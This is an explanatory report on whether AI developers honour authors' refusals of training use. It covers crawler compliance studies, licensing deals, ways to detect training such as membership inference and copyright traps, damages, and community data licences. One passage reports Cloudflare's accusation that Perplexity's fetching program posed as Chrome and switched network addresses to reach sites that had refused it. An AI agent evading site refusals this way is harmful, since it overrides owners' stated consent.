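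The promises leave a larger gap for text that developers get from third parties. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 lists third-party data as a separate source and mentions robots.txt only for the company's own crawler. The companies behind the shared signal of October 2026 have made no promise about Common Crawl either. So a developer could keep every promise in the table and still train on copies of the essays obtained from a third party.

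### Do the crawlers obey?

The best independent evidence comes from *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025), in which Duke researchers changed the robots.txt file of one busy university website every two weeks. The first version restricted almost nothing. The second called for a 30-second wait between pages, the third limited most bots to one directory, and the fourth barred most bots from the site. The last two versions exempted eight bots, mostly from search engines.

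The researchers measured compliance with the waiting rule by how often a bot left at least 30 seconds between requests, and with the other two rules by the share of its requests that went to permitted addresses. Under the full ban, the only permitted address was robots.txt, so a score of 100 percent means the bot fetched only that file.

| Bot | Wait 30 seconds | One directory only | Full ban |
|---|---|---|---|
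| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| Amazonbot (Amazon) | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Applebot (Apple) | 84% | 44% | 4% |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity) | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | 40% | 0% | 3% |
| Average for all bots | 62% | 31% | 26% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that bots are less likely to obey stricter rules. The averages probably exaggerate the difference, because many bots left 30 seconds between pages before anyone asked them to, and the study counted a bot that made a single visit as obeying the waiting rule. The pattern also doesn't hold for AI data scrapers, the category that includes GPTBot and ClaudeBot. As a group, they scored 56 percent on the waiting rule, 35 percent on the single-directory rule and 77 percent on the full ban. The care workers' file uses a full ban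 for these crawlers, so it relies on the rule they obeyed best.

The results also call for caution because they come from one website, and each rule lasted only two weeks. The scores depend on the name each bot gives, so a stranger's scraper that calls itself GPTBot counts against OpenAI, while a company's crawler that poses as an ordinary browser isn't counted. Kim and colleagues found signs of such impersonation. They also found that 15 of the 47 bots in the full-ban test never requested robots.txt. Fewer than 40 percent of AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked the file again within a week, so a new refusal may take time to affect them.

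Kim and colleagues describe an earlier, much smaller study in which seven AI crawlers visited a test site. The six whose operators had promised to respect robots.txt did so. The seventh, Bytespider, whose operator had made no such promise, ignored the file.

Commercial figures look worse. TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI companies for access, reported that AI bots ignored robots.txt in 13.26 percent of requests in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3 percent in the last quarter of 2024. TollBit has data from far more sites than a university does, but it has an interest in showing that robots.txt is inadequate. Its count also includes bots that fetch pages for users, so the figure can rise when people ask chatbots about more web pages, even if training crawlers behave the same.

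Darth Sahara (2026) reports in *ChatGPT-User обошёл robots.txt на 54% проверенных страниц*, on the Russian technology site iXBT, that ChatGPT-User bypassed robots.txt on 54 percent of the pages checked on European sites, more than any other bot in the comparison. User requests may also explain this high rate, which is consistent with OpenAI's stated policy. The figure is evidence about grounding and doesn't show that OpenAI trained on those pages.

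In December 2025, the chief executive of Cloudflare, which sells bot blocking, said the company had blocked 416 billion AI bot requests since 1 July. That total depends on how many pages AI bots request and how widely sites use Cloudflare's blocking tools. It isn't a count of broken rules, because a site can block a bot at the network level without ever having published a rule against it.

The 0.15 percent that Abu-Fadel cites from the tracking firm ScalePost is the share of crawler requests that were for robots.txt, which doesn't measure compliance. A fully compliant crawler that read the file once a day and then fetched 666 permitted pages would have the same share. To measure compliance, ScalePost would have to compare each request with the site's rules at the time.

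### Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity

In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, of disguising its crawler to visit sites that had refused it. Cloudflare had registered several new domains that no search engine had indexed and used robots.txt to forbid all bots from visiting them. It then asked Perplexity about the sites and received detailed answers about their contents.

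According to Cloudflare, when a site blocked Perplexity's declared bots, another program visited that identified itself as Chrome on a Mac and switched between network addresses outside Perplexity's published range. Cloudflare estimated that the declared bots made 20 to 25 million requests a day across its network and the disguised program made 3 to 6 million. In the same test, ChatGPT's bot read robots.txt and stopped. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began to block the disguised traffic.

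A Perplexity spokesman called the accusation a "sales pitch" and denied that the bot was Perplexity's. In a longer reply, the company argued that Cloudflare had confused Perplexity's traffic with that of BrowserBase, a service that runs automated browsers for many customers. The company said it made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through BrowserBase. It also argued that an assistant fetching a page for a user is not a crawler, and said it doesn't keep such pages or train on them.

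The reply about BrowserBase is a serious objection to Cloudflare's traffic estimate, which outsiders can't check, but it does much less to explain the test domains. If Perplexity gave accurate details of pages that no search engine had indexed, some program had fetched those pages for it. Perplexity's better argument is that robots.txt should not apply to a user's assistant, but then it is hard to see why the assistant would need to look like Chrome. Liu, Luo and colleagues note that few existing defences against AI crawlers are designed to resist a well-resourced company determined to scrape a site.

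### What obedience costs

Developers sometimes say that they can't build good models without using text whose owners object to it. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this claim. They trained two models with 1.5 billion weights each on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from Common Crawl. For one model, they first removed every site whose robots.txt file blocked major AI crawlers in January 2025, even if the site had been open when Common Crawl copied it. This reduced the dataset by 8 percent.

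On ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on everything averaged 42.5 percent and the compliant model 42.8. The compliant model's lead comes from a single test, which involves working out what a pronoun refers to. Without that test, the other model leads by 0.3 points, so there is no real difference between them. When the researchers also removed 1,158 news publishers from the training data, the average was 42.6. They think smaller sites and reposts supplied most of the missing facts.

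Respecting opt-outs reduced performance more clearly in medicine. The researchers took a model that had been trained on 1.6 trillion tokens without the sites that had opted out, and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without the medical sites among them. Adding those sites raised its score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4 to 63.0 percent, and on a set of health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9 percent. The benefit was less clear in a shorter run. The model trained on everything was also better at resisting false statements written to mislead it and at using facts from tables and lists.

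These models are tiny by current standards, and Fan and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for larger ones. Their method also removed less text than it might seem to. They searched both datasets for long passages that matched articles from the New York Times site. The share of documents with a match fell only from 0.354 to 0.267 percent, partly because other sites had republished the articles.

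Swiss universities applied the same kind of filter at a much larger scale to the training data for Apertus, a family of models they released in September 2025. The developers, who include several of the same researchers, applied robots.txt files from January 2025 to pages that crawlers had collected in earlier years. They trained models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights on about 15 trillion tokens. The larger one scored about as well as Meta's Llama 3.1 model of the same size on the team's tests of general language understanding. The two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the filter's effect on performance, but it shows that a developer can apply refusals to old data and still produce a useful model.

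The Common Pile, a dataset that the nonprofit EleutherAI and its partners released in June 2025, contains eight terabytes of text from thirty sources, all in the public domain or under an open licence. Its builders trained two models on it, with 7 billion weights each, and reported results competitive with Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of similar size, which Meta had trained on much less restricted data. The Llama models were already old by then, and the best small models of 2025, trained on many times more text, did considerably better.

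Neither project would accept the care workers' use limit. Apertus would leave the essays out because of the refusal in robots.txt, and it publishes its weights under Apache 2.0, a licence that bans no uses. The Common Pile follows a definition of openness that rules out any restriction on the purpose of use, so it excludes even text that is free for everyone except businesses. Its builders would exclude a text with an ethical condition because they take licences more seriously than almost anyone else in the field.

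Developers lose little by obeying refusals, which weakens the case for ignoring them. This also confirms that the care workers have little bargaining power, since a developer can drop 8 percent of its data, and then over a thousand news publishers, without a measurable loss of general ability. The medical result suggests that writers of specialised text have somewhat more bargaining power, but only if a large share of them act together.

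### Buying a licence

Developers negotiate with some owners. In May 2024 News Corp, which publishes the Wall Street Journal and The Times, signed a five-year deal with OpenAI that the Journal valued at more than 250 million dollars. Many recent deals cover current text used to ground AI answers. According to Winsome Marketing's *Meta Pays News Publishers for AI Training Data*, Meta's agreements with publishers including Reuters, CNN, Fox News and Le Monde let its chatbot answer questions about the news with links to their articles, although the headline refers to training. Guaglione (2026) reports in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* that in November 2026 Yahoo became the first customer of the Internet Licensing Collective, which offers to pay publishers for content used in AI search.

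A few known deals restrict what a model may do. HarperCollins offered authors of some older non-fiction books 2,500 dollars per title for three years of AI training by a company that Bloomberg identified as Microsoft. The terms reportedly limited the model's output to 200 consecutive words or 5 percent of a book's text. Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, announced similar limits on verbatim extracts in its deal with Microsoft. The developer accepted these conditions, but they protect book sales, and a developer can meet them with a filter that compares outputs with the licensed text. Such a filter can't check conditions on how people use the model, such as a requirement that a hospital tell its patients about a microphone.

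Reddit's policy on public content is much closer to the care workers' use limit. The policy, announced in May 2024, bars companies that license Reddit posts from using them for background checks, facial recognition or government surveillance. Reddit has licensed posts to Google and OpenAI. The contracts are private, so it isn't clear whether they repeat these bans, or whether the bans cover customers' use of a model trained on the posts as well as direct searches of the posts. A care home's hidden microphone would probably fall outside the bans anyway, because it is not government surveillance and doesn't use anything from Reddit.

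Twitter enforced a similar rule in 2016. After the American Civil Liberties Union published evidence that police used a product called Geofeedia to monitor protesters through social media, Twitter cut off Geofeedia's access to its data. Losing access hurt Geofeedia because it needed new posts every day. A developer that has finished training on the care workers' essays doesn't need them again, so a supplier of fixed text can't apply the same pressure unless the developer also wants the supplier's future work.

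No publicly known deal for text appears to set conditions on a model's values. The closest is News Corp's deal with OpenAI, whose announcement said the publisher would share its expertise to help ensure high journalistic standards across OpenAI's products. This lets News Corp offer advice, but the announcement mentions no right to review a model and no duty on OpenAI to follow the advice. The absence of public examples is only weak evidence that such conditions don't exist, because companies rarely publish these contracts. UTS (2024) noted, for example, that the details of Meta's 2024 deal with Reuters were not public. Still, a publisher that had won a say over a chatbot's values would have good reason to announce it.

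### Getting permission through the developer's own terms

A developer can also avoid a condition by changing its rules for dealing with the author. Microsoft will do this in a small way when it retires its NoArchive and NoCache tags. According to Sasson, pages without a new preference by then will default to allowing grounding, so a publisher that relied on an old tag and hasn't set a new preference will lose its refusal even if it still objects.

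In October 2026, Meta announced new Commercial Terms, due to take effect on 30 October, that would let it crawl the websites of businesses that use its services. Southern (2026) reports in *Meta's New Terms Expand Crawling Rights Beyond Advertisers* that Meta could have used the content to train its products. Kubicki (2026) explains in *Meta Commercial Terms allow AI crawling from Oct 30* that the terms covered any business with a Facebook Page, an Instagram account or a WhatsApp channel, even if it never bought an advertisement. The previous Commercial Terms had no crawling clause.

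Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, reported on the clause on 15 October. Guaglione's *Meta delays rollout of updated commercial terms amid publishers' collective pushback* (2026) reports that the next day Meta removed the word "train" and limited the stated purpose to "advertising and business products". Publishers were not satisfied, perhaps because an AI model can easily be part of a business product. The News/Media Alliance, which represents more than 2,000 publishers, argued that its members might have to choose between giving Meta their content for free and losing their audience on its platforms. Critics also objected that the terms would have applied to business clients even if they opposed them, according to The Free Speech Center's *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping* (2026).

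Meta replied that it was only consolidating overlapping terms, that the update did not change how it crawled, and that owners could still use robots.txt to signal their preferences. Its crawling may well have stayed the same, but the clause would have changed the legal position of a publisher that later sued. With the owner's permission, Meta would not have needed a copyright exception, and following robots.txt would have been voluntary.

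Suppose the care workers' association had a Facebook Page and kept using it after the terms took effect. The terms on its website would forbid training on the essays without accepting its AI licence, but its agreement with Meta would allow Meta to crawl the site. Meta would have a strong argument that the agreement prevailed, because the association had accepted Meta's terms and Meta had never accepted the association's. The association could reply that "advertising and business products" didn't include a general chatbot. If the individual care workers had kept the copyright in their essays, it could also reply that it had no right to let Meta use them. Both replies would be more complicated than pointing to a refusal.

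*Meta pulls down controversial terms of service* (Tameez, 2026) reports that Meta first postponed the terms to 20 November and then, on 5 November, delayed them indefinitely. Within three weeks of the first news report, organised publishers had stopped a large developer from changing its contract, which is faster than any lawsuit over training. The publishers had trade bodies, lawyers and access to lawmakers, and they were defending a refusal, which is the simplest condition to explain.

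The pause leaves Meta's older advertising terms in place. *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* (Southern, 2026) notes that these terms already let the company crawl advertisers' sites, including for training. If the association has ever paid to promote a conference on Facebook under those terms, it may already have given Meta the permission it withholds on its website.

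## Finding out whether a condition was broken and what a court can order

Suppose a developer trained on the care workers' essays despite the refusal in robots.txt. The association needs some evidence before it sues, because a plaintiff in an American court must state facts that make its claim plausible before it can demand the developer's records.

### Logs, public datasets and official summaries

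The association's server log records when each visitor came, which pages it fetched, its network address and the name it gave. If GPTBot fetched 1,900 essays in one night from an address that OpenAI publishes as its own, OpenAI can hardly deny copying them. The log doesn't show whether the essays passed OpenAI's filters and were used to train a model. Many servers delete their logs after a few weeks, so the association has to start saving them before it suspects anyone.

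If the developer has released its training data, a search can show whether the association's essays are in it. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues searched 8.3 tebibytes of data behind the open model OLMo 2 for passages of at least 40 words that matched their test documents (*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, 2026). The association could search for a distinctive sentence from each essay. With a closed model, it can only search sources such as Common Crawl, and a match there shows that the developer could have obtained the essays.

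The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. In its 2025 template, the European Commission asks them to name the large public datasets they used and to list the top 10 percent of domains they scraped, measured by amount of content. Smaller companies list 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The association's site might make the list, since most domains supply only a few pages, but an individual nurse's blog probably wouldn't. The list doesn't identify individual pages, and a developer that took the essays from Common Crawl may have to name only the archive.

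The EU's AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, can ask developers for more. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent developers its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. 高 (2026) writes in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that the office can demand technical documents and require a developer to withdraw a model. But a complaint to the office doesn't entitle the association to see what the developer hands over.

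California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind generative AI systems offered to Californians. The summary must cover the datasets' sources or owners, whether they include copyrighted material, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and when the data was collected. The law doesn't require a list of domains or works. A developer can write that it used public web pages, some of them under copyright, without giving the care workers any way to tell whether their text was included.

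### Disclosure in a lawsuit

Once an American lawsuit gets past its first stage, each side can demand relevant documents and question the other's staff under oath. This usually produces the best evidence, because it comes from the developer's own files. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* that the fair use ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic* relied entirely on documents and company admissions, with no technical test of the model.

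Disclosure is expensive, though. In the New York case against OpenAI, the newspapers' lawyers and experts searched the training data on computers that OpenAI provided. They had spent more than 150 hours on this by November 2024, when OpenAI's engineers accidentally erased some of their work.

### Testing the model itself

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a model trained on a particular text. It relies on the fact that training makes a text slightly more predictable to the model. In its simplest form it has four steps:

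1. Run the essay through the model and record the probability, p, that the model gives to each actual next token.
2. Calculate the loss, which is the average of −log p over all the tokens. A lower loss means that the model found the essay more predictable.
3. Calculate the loss for similar essays that the model cannot have seen.
4. If the essay's loss is lower than nearly all of theirs, infer that the model trained on it.

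An essay in plain, conventional English has a low loss on any model, so better tests also compare its loss with that on a reference model that never saw the essay. Researchers often summarise a test by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random training text above a random unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

Early tests seemed to work well, partly because of how researchers chose the unseen texts. One common benchmark, WikiMIA, used Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 as training texts and pages about events after the start of 2023 as unseen ones. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) describes a program that looked only for dates in each passage, without consulting a model. It identified 52.3 percent of the training texts while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the others. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) reports that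 the tests also separated older Wikipedia text from the post-2023 text when the model had trained on neither. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, found strong differences between the training and unseen texts in all six datasets they examined.

Fairer comparisons give much weaker results. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests that a text leaves little trace because developers train on enormous datasets and usually go through them only once. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained many reference models to strengthen the test, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, matched training and unseen texts by wording and, where possible, by date and quality. The best of 18 methods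 averaged an AUC of 0.68, and badly matched texts could shift a method's AUC by up to 0.42.

Banaei and colleagues ran the cleanest experiment. They prepared 7,814 pairs of similar documents and chose one from each pair at random to add to OLMo 2's training data. They then repeated a late stage of the model's training, covering 50 billion tokens, with the chosen documents included. For comparison, they had the released model, which was trained on the same data without the added documents. No real investigator would have such a nearly ideal reference.

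Training on a new document once raised the probability the model assigned to each of its tokens by about 2 percent on average. This effect varied so much between documents that the test detected only 3.8 percent of them when it wrongly flagged 1 percent of unseen ones. Among scientific papers, the share detected rose from 6 percent after one exposure to 79 percent after eight, although the latter figure rests on only about a hundred pairs.

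A collection is far easier to test than a single document. With the ideal reference, 13 matched pairs gave an 80 percent chance of detecting training at the usual 5 percent significance level. With an earlier public version of the model as the reference, the test needed 87 pairs. About 89 percent of the average effect remained after the later training that turns a base model into a chatbot.

To test whether a model was trained on its 2,000 essays, the association would need similar essays that the model had never seen. Banaei and colleagues found that scientific papers they had never inserted also became more predictable, because the model had trained on others like them. This shift was larger than the effect of inserting a paper. Without matched essays, the association might detect only that a developer had trained on other nurses' writing. It could write new essays in similar pairs and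 flip a coin to decide which essay in each pair to publish and which to keep secret. A hundred pairs would be a reasonable start, though nobody has shown that this is enough for a large commercial model.

Two obstacles would remain. First, closed models rarely give outsiders the token probabilities that these tests need. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) offers a test that instead looks for overlaps between the text and what the model writes, but it relies partly on benchmarks that may have the date problem. Second, a developer can train on paraphrases. Ertan and colleagues found that this sharply weakened the tests on fine-tuned models, and concluded that membership inference alone is insufficient evidence of copying.

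### Copyright traps

A copyright trap for language models is a unique passage that an author plants in a text and later tests for, much as mapmakers used to add fictitious streets to catch anyone who copied their maps. A trap only works if developers train on it, whereas a canary string helps them filter the text out. The author can generate other passages in the same way and keep them secret to compare with the trap. The model will not have seen these passages, and they do not differ from the trap in date.

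In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) planted artificial passages, or traps, in thousands of public-domain books and had a model with 1.3 billion weights trained on the books. They compared each trap's loss on that model with its loss on a reference model. The table gives the AUC for traps of different lengths, repeated different numbers of times within a book.

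| Length of trap | 10 repetitions | 100 repetitions | 1,000 repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

Only the longest trap came close to being useful, and only when it was repeated 1,000 times. The model was trained on the books twice, so it processed that trap about 2,000 times. At that length and number of repetitions, less predictable traps worked better, with the AUC rising from about 0.65 for the most predictable to about 0.8 for the least.

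The association could hide the same 100-token trap from readers in the HTML of each of its 2,000 essays, but a program that extracts only the main text might discard it. The trap would also be close to 500 bytes long, the length at which Olmo 3's builders start deleting repeated passages. Several different traps would give stronger evidence than one, but each would need about a thousand copies.

### When a customer breaks the use limit

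All this evidence concerns whether a developer trained on the text despite a refusal. A breach of the use limit happens later, when one of the developer's customers uses the model in a prohibited way, and it leaves no trace in the essays or the model's weights.

Suppose a daughter finds a hidden microphone in her mother's room at a care home. The association would have to learn which company supplied the monitoring software, which model the software uses, whether that model trained on the essays, and whether the developer's contracts passed on the ban. Membership inference might help show whether the model trained on the essays. For the rest, the association would have to rely on product manuals, purchasing records, former employees or a lawsuit.

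A court can order a developer to disclose how people use its model. In the New York case, OpenAI had to produce 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. But if the software company runs published weights on its own computers, the developer has no such records. The association therefore needs a way for patients, families and staff to report hidden monitors, because they are most likely to find them.

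### Damages and the Anthropic settlement

An author who proves infringement in the United States can claim her actual losses and the infringer's related profits. She can instead ask for statutory damages, which are normally $750 to $30,000 per work and can reach $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Statutory damages and legal fees are generally available only if she registered the work before the infringement began, or within three months of first publication. If she registered later, she can still sue, but she has to prove her losses or the infringer's profits.

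The largest payment so far came from the *Bartz* settlement. *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) approved a fund of 1.5 billion dollars for 482,460 books, or about 3,000 dollars each. Anthropic had downloaded the books from two pirate libraries, LibGen and Pirate Library Mirror. The settlement covered only books with an ISBN or Amazon identifier and a timely copyright registration, so the care workers' web essays would not have qualified.

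Anthropic's settlement with authors over pirated books is poor evidence of what a court would award for training on openly published essays. The judge had already held that training was fair use, and the surviving claim concerned the pirated copies. Associated Press' *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026) describes the books as used to train Claude, but Anthropic told the court that no part of either pirate collection was in the training data of any model it had released commercially.

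According to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement*, Anthropic must destroy the files it downloaded and any copies made from them, unless it has a legal duty to preserve them. Authors gave up claims over Anthropic's copying of the listed books up to 25 August 2025, but kept claims over its later conduct and its models' outputs. One objector wanted Anthropic's models deleted, but the court replied that this went beyond the settlement.

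Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) calculates that owners should get about 3,127 dollars per claimed book after lawyers' fees and costs. Authors whose publishers still hold the rights often have to split this equally with the publisher. The official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, gave the week of 23 November 2026 as the expected date for the first payments, about 70 percent of each award.

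### Stopping the use and deleting the model

A judge can also issue an injunction against further copying. To get one, the author must show a lasting harm that money wouldn't adequately remedy, and the judge also weighs the hardship to both sides and the public interest. An order to remove the essays from the developer's datasets would be fairly modest, because it would prevent their use in future training runs but leave existing models unchanged.

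Copyright law also lets courts order the destruction of infringing copies and of items "by means of which such copies may be reproduced". The New York Times has asked for the destruction of OpenAI's models under this rule, which is easier to defend if a model can reproduce the newspaper's articles. The care workers' essays are a tiny part of a large training dataset, so a judge would probably find it disproportionate to destroy a whole model over them.

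The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has already made companies delete models. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete facial-recognition models developed with its users' photos. The FTC had alleged that Everalbum misled users about facial recognition and about deleting their photos. In 2022 the FTC required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy any algorithms built from data it had collected from children without their parents' permission.

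These orders came from settlements over deceptive practices and children's privacy, and they involved models much smaller than those behind chatbots. Authors can't demand such an order themselves. But a developer that publicly promises to honour the shared training signal and secretly ignores it might be deceiving the public, which would give the FTC a reason to investigate even if the training was fair use.

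Developers may offer machine unlearning as an alternative to deletion. The reliable method is to retrain the model without the essays, but for a large model this can cost as much as the original training. Cheaper methods adjust the existing weights to make the text less predictable, but they may only hide what the model learned. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2024 that models treated this way retained about 21 percent of the targeted knowledge on average, and that storing their weights at lower precision, a common way to save memory, raised this to 83 percent.

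A court would also find it hard to check whether unlearning had worked. If a test can't reliably detect whether a single essay was in the training data, it can't confirm that the essay's influence has been removed.

If a use limit is broken, the most useful court order would make the developer enforce its contract and cut off the care home's supplier. Contract damages would probably be tiny, since the hidden microphone cost the association no money. The licence could set the damages in advance, but American courts enforce such a term only if the sum is a reasonable estimate of the loss and not a penalty.

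### What the association might recover

Suppose the association sues a developer in the United States, and that:

- it owns the copyright in all 2,000 essays and registered each one before the developer copied it;
- the developer's records show that it trained on all of them;
- the court rejects fair use and counts every essay as a separate work;
- the court awards the normal minimum of 750 dollars per work.

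The association would receive 2,000 × 750 = 1.5 million dollars. The total is very sensitive to these assumptions.

| If one assumption changes | Recovery |
|---|---|
| The parties settle at the *Bartz* rate of about 3,000 dollars per work | 6 million dollars |
| The court treats the essays as one compilation | 750 to 30,000 dollars, or up to 150,000 if the copying was wilful |
| The association registered only after the copying | About 94,000 dollars |
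| Training was fair use | Nothing |

The 94,000 dollars is a rough estimate of a lost licence fee. It uses the 2,500 dollars per book that HarperCollins offered its authors, and treats the association's three million words as 37.5 books of 80,000 words.

Registering the whole collection at once costs very little, but makes it easier for the developer to argue that the essays are a single work under the compilation rule. Registering the essays separately would cost 130,000 dollars, at 65 dollars each.

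If the association had a 30 percent chance of defeating fair use, which is only a guess, and everything else went its way, the claim would be worth 450,000 dollars on average before legal costs. The plaintiffs' lawyers in *Bartz* reported about 22,500 hours of work by December 2025, at an average rate of roughly 790 dollars an hour. At that rate, 450,000 dollars pays for about 570 hours. The developer might have to pay the association's legal fees if the association won, but few lawyers would risk going unpaid for one small association, so the association would probably have to sue together with many other authors.

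## Licences held by communities, with controlled access to the text

The association's troubles begin when a developer takes the essays before agreeing to any conditions. Some communities instead keep their data on their own servers or with a host they trust, and give a developer a copy only after the developer accepts their terms. The best-known examples come from speakers of Māori and of African languages. Most involve recorded speech, which developers need for transcription software, but the method also works for text.

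### CARE and the case against open licences

In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous researchers and advocates, published the CARE principles for data about Indigenous peoples:

- **Collective benefit:** the people the data comes from should gain from its use.
- **Authority to control:** they should govern how others collect and use it.
- **Responsibility:** those who work with the data should show how their work supports these people.
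- **Ethics:** the people's rights and wellbeing should come first at every stage.

CARE complements an older set of principles, FAIR, under which research data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A dataset can meet all four FAIR principles even if nobody consulted the people whose language it contains. CARE is not legally binding by itself, so a community still needs a licence or a contract.

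Open licences suit FAIR better than CARE because they offer everyone the same terms. In *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*, Okorie and Omino (2025) illustrate this with a story based on their conversations with African data scientists. In it, researchers build a dataset in 20 African languages, and their funder releases it under CC0, which waives all rights. A global company then uses it to make a translation tool that the schools and start-ups behind the project can't afford. In *noodl An experiment in equitable data licensing*, a review commissioned by the Mozilla Foundation, Tarkowski (2026) adds that a large company may capture the market before local firms can raise the money to use the same data.

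### Te Hiku Media

Te Hiku Media is a charitable broadcaster that belongs to five Māori iwi (tribes) in the far north of New Zealand. In 2018 it asked Māori speakers to read sentences aloud, and in ten days about 2,500 people recorded 310 hours of speech. When Lionbridge, an American language-services company, offered 45 dollars an hour for Māori recordings, Te Hiku refused because it did not want foreign companies to sell the language back to Māori.

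Te Hiku Media has adapted its Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori word for guardianship, for several tools. Kukutai (2024) notes that the version for Papa Reo, its online language-processing service, forbids surveillance, tracking and building collections of Māori language data. The version for its transcription tool, Kaituhi, forbids using the tool to build Māori datasets or language models. According to Te Hiku Media, people who upload recordings to Kaituhi remain the guardians of those recordings. Te Hiku becomes the guardian of users' recordings in its pronunciation app, Rongo, and may use them to improve its own models.

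Te Hiku calls this a "living license" that will change as necessary, and some of its terms depend on Māori values and protocols. A developer might struggle to apply those terms alone, but it can ask Te Hiku about them before it gets access. If the developer and Te Hiku later disagreed, a judge would find the terms harder to apply.

Te Hiku used its recordings to build its own speech recogniser. In *Future-proofing te reo with data science*, Cleary (2024) gives its accuracy as 92 percent and cites *Time* magazine's report that it outperformed similar attempts by large technology companies. Te Hiku runs its tools as online services, so it can cut off a user who breaks the rules.

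Te Hiku may also have to accept conditions when it needs other people's recordings. A media release from RNZ (2024), New Zealand's public broadcaster, lists four conditions on recordings that were apparently for Te Hiku's tools. One bars financial gain from access to the recordings. Another requires a review of whether the tools have improved at handling dialects and transcribing names no longer in use. The review condition has a modest influence on how a model behaves, and a reviewer can check it by listening to recordings and reading the transcripts.

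### Nwulite Obodo and Esethu

Okorie and Omino, who teach law in South Africa and Kenya, developed the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence with colleagues in 2024. All users must credit the source and share adaptations under the same licence. Before using the data, users in countries that the World Bank classes as high-income must also provide a benefit that the dataset's provider chooses, such as money, computing power or a share in the work.

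Okorie and Omino write that users in Africa and other developing countries may use the data commercially only outside those regions, but Tarkowski finds no general restriction on commercial use in the legal text. A Nairobi start-up would need to know which reading is correct before selling a transcription app in Kenya. Tarkowski also points out that the benefit duty does not apply to Chinese companies because China is not classed as high-income.

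As of April 2026, only one dataset used the licence. It contains 51 hours of Dholuo, a Kenyan language with about five million speakers, read aloud by 59 people. Community representatives helped choose the licence after workshops on the options. The Maseno Centre for Applied Artificial Intelligence, at a Kenyan university, manages the dataset and forbids users to repost it, identify the speakers or imitate their voices. But the Centre's datasheet, *DhoNam* (2025), says only that users from developed countries "are encouraged" to form partnerships that benefit the community. A company could argue that the provider never specified any benefit that users had to give.

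Lelapa AI, a South African research company, took a narrower approach in its Esethu licence, which favours African users. *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) describes the licence's first dataset, ten hours of isiXhosa read by eight speakers. Anyone may use it for non-commercial purposes. Companies need a separate agreement and must pay a fee, but Lelapa and its data partner waive the fee for African companies. A company counts as African if it is registered and has its headquarters in an African country, or if it operates elsewhere but its largest shareholding is African. An American-owned company registered and headquartered in Nairobi would therefore seem to qualify.

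All proceeds must fund more recordings in isiXhosa or another African language. Rajab and colleagues project that the dataset could grow from 10 to 893 hours in a year if monthly fees start at 1 percent of its original cost and rise by 20 percent each quarter. But those fees would total only about 16 percent of the original cost, enough for fewer than two more hours at the same price. The data is still useful, since further training on it cut an existing model's word error rate from 35.6 to 31.0 percent.

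The non-commercial licence also lets people pass copies on, so a company could get the recordings from a researcher without signing the commercial agreement and then claim fair use in an American court.

### Mozilla Data Collective

Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, created Mozilla Data Collective for communities that don't want to run their own platform. It opened in November 2025 with more than 30,000 hours of speech in 300 languages, according to Axios' *Mozilla establishes AI data-sharing collective* (2025). By May 2026 it had over 600 datasets from more than 190 organisations (Mozilla Foundation, 2026) and had become a separate British company.

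The owner of each dataset on the Mozilla Data Collective chooses its terms. SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI’s data economy around trust* (2026) lists options from fully open sharing to limits by purpose or country. The platform reviews each dataset and rejects copyrighted material that the uploader doesn't have the rights to, even if they claim fair use. Owners can also approve each request before anyone downloads the data. Since July they have been able to charge for access. They keep the whole fee, and the buyer pays the platform another 5 percent.

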